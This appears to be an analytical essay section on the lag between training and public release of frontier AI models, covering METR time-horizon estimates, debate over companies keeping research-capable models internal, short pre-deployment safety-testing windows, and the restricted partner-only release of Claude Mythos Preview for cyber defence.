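Measured by time to open access, the older systems do look slower. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, a shorter lag than for GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 and roughly the same as for DALL-E 2. Anthropic may have been quicker still with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in late January 2025 that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. That implies a lag of two to five months for the first version, released in June 2024, though he could have meant the October 2024 version, for which the lag would be six to nine months.

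The interval from training to announcement, by contrast, was longer for GPT-4 than for GPT-2 or DALL-E 2. If the estimated training dates are right, the public heard of GPT-2 at most 100 days after training and of DALL-E 2 at most 126. It heard of GPT-4 only on the day of release, about seven months after training. Before ChatGPT, developers often published a paper or blog post first and opened the system later. Since then, they have usually announced a model on the day customers can start using it. People therefore wait less time between hearing about a model and using it, but that wait doesn't measure how long the model existed before they heard of it.

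Three or four later models are too few to establish a trend. Two of the six older systems were never released to the public, so calling them "slower" is an understatement, and they have no interval from training to release to compare.

### Which systems are missing

This report covers these six systems because they became famous. Release helps make a system famous, as it did for GPT-3 when early users posted about it, so a list of well-known systems favours those that people could try.

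Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 and first let small groups of the public try it in August 2022, 15 months later. It announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022 and began offering it to outside developers in March 2023.

Adding less famous systems changes the results more than any refinement of the dates would. DeepMind never released AlphaCode, Chinchilla, Flamingo, Gato or Sparrow, and OpenAI never released the first DALL-E or the full GLIDE. With these seven included, nine of the thirteen systems have never become openly available, so the median lag to open access is "never". For the six famous systems alone, the median was 464 to 601 days.

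Some omissions instead make the lags look longer than they were. OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 on the day it announced the model, and Meta seems to have published OPT-175B only about four months after training it. Universities and small companies often put a model's weights online with the paper. A full census would include many more very short lags and many more systems that were never released, so hardly any system would have a lag close to the average.

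### Why equal waits can hide unequal gaps

A lag in days measures how long outsiders waited, but how far behind they were by the end also depends on how fast the technology was moving.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a way to put progress on a single scale. They collected 170 tasks in software and machine learning, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to research problems of eight hours or more, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then had AI models try the same tasks. For each model they fitted the curve

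$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works.

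GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is 3,300 times longer, or between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years. A line fitted to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

If the horizon of the best models doubles every $D$ days, it grows during a wait of $L$ days by a factor of

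$$2^{L/D}$$

The longest wait between GPT-3's training and its announcement that is consistent with the evidence is 240 days, which gives $2^{240/207} \approx 2.2$. Across the confidence interval for $D$, the result ranges from 2.0 to 2.7.

Progress has probably sped up since then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), judges that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and have become harder to measure. The table repeats the calculation for shorter doubling times, the last of which is hypothetical.

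| Doubling time | Basis | Growth during 240 days | Wait that gives growth of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 2.2 times | 240 days |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, 2025 | 3.4 times | 157 days |
| 100 days | Hypothetical | 5.3 times | 116 days |

The last column is more useful for comparing periods. At the 2025 rate, holding a model for just over five months would leave the public as far behind as an eight-month wait did at the older rate, and Gopher's year of secrecy corresponds to about seven and a half months. A developer could therefore shorten the wait before release every year and still leave the public further behind.

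The formula assumes that the models available to outsiders don't improve while the developer progresses along the trend, but they often do. If a rival releases something similar during the wait, as Stability AI did while DALL-E 2 was still behind a waitlist, the public falls behind by less than the formula gives. The formula also compares the released model with whatever the company has by the time of release, which may be a half-trained successor that nobody can use yet.

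### How far to trust the measure

METR's tasks don't test Go, protein structure prediction or image generation, so the calculation applies only to the three language models among the six systems. Even for those, the same factor can represent very different increases in task length. Tripling the horizon took early models from two-second tasks to six-second ones, but it would take a recent model from five-hour tasks to fifteen-hour ones.

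*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it estimates from the data how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A lag between training and release that occurred while models were moving through this easier range would therefore seem to hold back more capability than it did.

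A second weakness is that Kwa and colleagues plot each model at its announcement date, so the trend already includes the lags it is being used to interpret. If every developer had waited equally long, the whole line would shift sideways and keep its slope. But if the typical lag between training and announcement fell from 240 days in 2019 to 60 in 2025, the training dates of GPT-2 and o3 would be 180 days further apart than their announcements. The doubling time would then be about 224 days instead of 207, an 8% error that is too small to undermine the argument.

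The GPT-3 point on the line has a worse problem. Kwa and colleagues could no longer test the original model, so they plotted its replacement, davinci-002, at GPT-3's release date. OpenAI describes the two as equivalent, but davinci-002 was trained on newer data.

Uncertainty in the human task times affects the individual horizons more than the slope of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis treating those times as uncertain, because some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The study could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which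 could change the doubling time too.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and hardly affected older ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Two neighbouring models are too few to calculate a reliable doubling time. The central estimates imply about 58 days, at which rate horizons would grow 18-fold during a 240-day wait, but the bottom of the interval implies almost no growth. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone is wider than the growth that an eight-month lag would produce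 at any of the rates in the table.

METR keeps its current estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning in May 2026, on the day it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR publishes estimates only for models that are already public, and skips some of those, so its chart cannot show the capabilities of companies' unreleased models, which have to be estimated from the formula.

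Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the whole approach is misleading. He compared horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for AI on their own staff's work. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The size of the gap matters little for lags, because a constant error in $h$ cancels when one horizon is divided by another. The slower growth matters more, because if ability at real work doubles more slowly than ability at METR's tidy tasks, an eight-month wait leaves outsiders less far behind than the table suggests. However, this evidence is only four months of data from one company, and Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their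 tidier and messier tasks, even though models did worse on the messy ones.

### Past lags in the argument over internal models

Since 2025, the argument about lags has centred on models that could speed up AI research. A company might gain more by using such a model than by selling it.

The usual precedent is GPT-4. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, cite the six months that OpenAI reported spending on safety research and testing before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites the same six months as a period when the model was available inside the company. It adds that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and that OpenAI did the same with an unfinished GPT-5.5. Its purpose is legal, because if models regularly go through a period of internal use, European law has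 to be clear about whether its rules apply during that period, however long it lasts.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The sample was small and partly self-selected, since the team invited 182 people and some participants recommended others.

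The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a released model also helps competitors. In ten interviews, they cited the shortage of computing power. Chips used to answer customers' questions can't be used for experiments at the same time, and one researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, they mentioned the risk that others would copy the model or use it irresponsibly.

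On the other side, people brought up money in ten interviews. The founder of a start-up pointed out that the companies must raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue. "Holding a model back is expensive," he said. Others thought no company could afford to hold back a model while its rivals sold theirs. In seven interviews, people raised the possibility that governments would step in.

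The record before ChatGPT gives the second group some support. OpenAI, which needed revenue, let outsiders use GPT-3 within about eight months of training, while DeepMind had Google's money and let no outsiders use Gopher. But commercial pressure got customers access to GPT-3 much sooner than the public, who waited another 525 days. Companies also open systems for other reasons, as DeepMind did when it gave AlphaFold 2 away.

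Those who expect long internal use can point to Gopher, though DeepMind's reasons for keeping it are only partly known. Their main argument has no precedent among the six, because none of those systems could do a researcher's job. Keeping one internal meant giving up sales or publicity for little in return. A model that could replace expensive staff would give its developer a stronger reason to keep it. Naam reports that METR examined internal data from Anthropic and found that the company's models are already accelerating AI progress. The six lags date from before developers had that reason to keep a model, so they cannot show how strong it will be.

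The time companies give outside testers is better evidence that competition shortens the wait. Testers had DALL-E 2 for between 37 and 64 days before its announcement. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the published figures for later models, though an AI model did much of the research.

| Model | Released | Outside access or testing before release |
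|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers about 7 months ahead |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR had 6 days to test it |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR had an earlier version for 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR received a first version 4 weeks ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | The UK's AI Security Institute tested it for 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The same institute had 3 working days |

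The European Union's code of practice for such models considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests, and of these later models only GPT-5 came close. Apollo Research, another testing group, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. The list covers only models for which a company or tester published a figure, and a model that was tested briefly may still have had a long internal wait beforehand. Still, a company with months to spare would have little reason to give testers only three days.

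Both sides may be right about different models. One researcher told Field and colleagues that companies will train a large model, keep it, and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones to sell. Each product could then come out a few weeks after its training, while the best model is never released. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019, when it released a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full one.

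### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the recent case of a company restricting a model that has the best-documented dates. Anthropic used it internally for 42 days before announcing it, then gave it only to selected partners.

The danger from Mythos Preview was more concrete than anything OpenAI feared from GPT-2. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before any public release of the model.

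Landolt and colleagues argue for giving defenders access to a model first, to make up for their longer task. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, and wait for millions of users to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker usually finishes first, and a stronger model speeds up both without changing that. In the team's simulations, this head start was best for defenders and for the developer, but the estimates of what each side could do came from a panel of language models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

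Commey sets out what the head start has to achieve. Suppose that defenders finish their repairs at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, that capable attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that the developer opens the model to everyone after $\tau$ years. If both waits follow the simplest random pattern, with the same chance of ending on any given day, defenders finish before either event with probability

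$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey's baseline assumes that attackers take just over a year on average ($\lambda = 0.95$) to find another route. If defenders need three months on average ($\mu = 4$), a three-month head start succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month one 74%. Even an unlimited delay succeeds only 81% of the time, because some attackers find another route before defenders are ready. Most of the benefit comes early, and waiting longer mainly keeps the model from everyone else.

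Among the earlier cases, GPT-2 between May and November 2019 most resembles Mythos Preview. Both developers announced a model, described its capabilities, and gave the full version only to approved organisations because they feared misuse by others. Anthropic gave its partners access on the day of the announcement, whereas OpenAI took about 11 weeks to begin sharing the full GPT-2. OpenAI's partners studied the model, while Anthropic's used it to repair software, so Anthropic's period of restricted access had a direct use.

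The method of control comes from GPT-3: Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview, so it could add or remove partners at any time.
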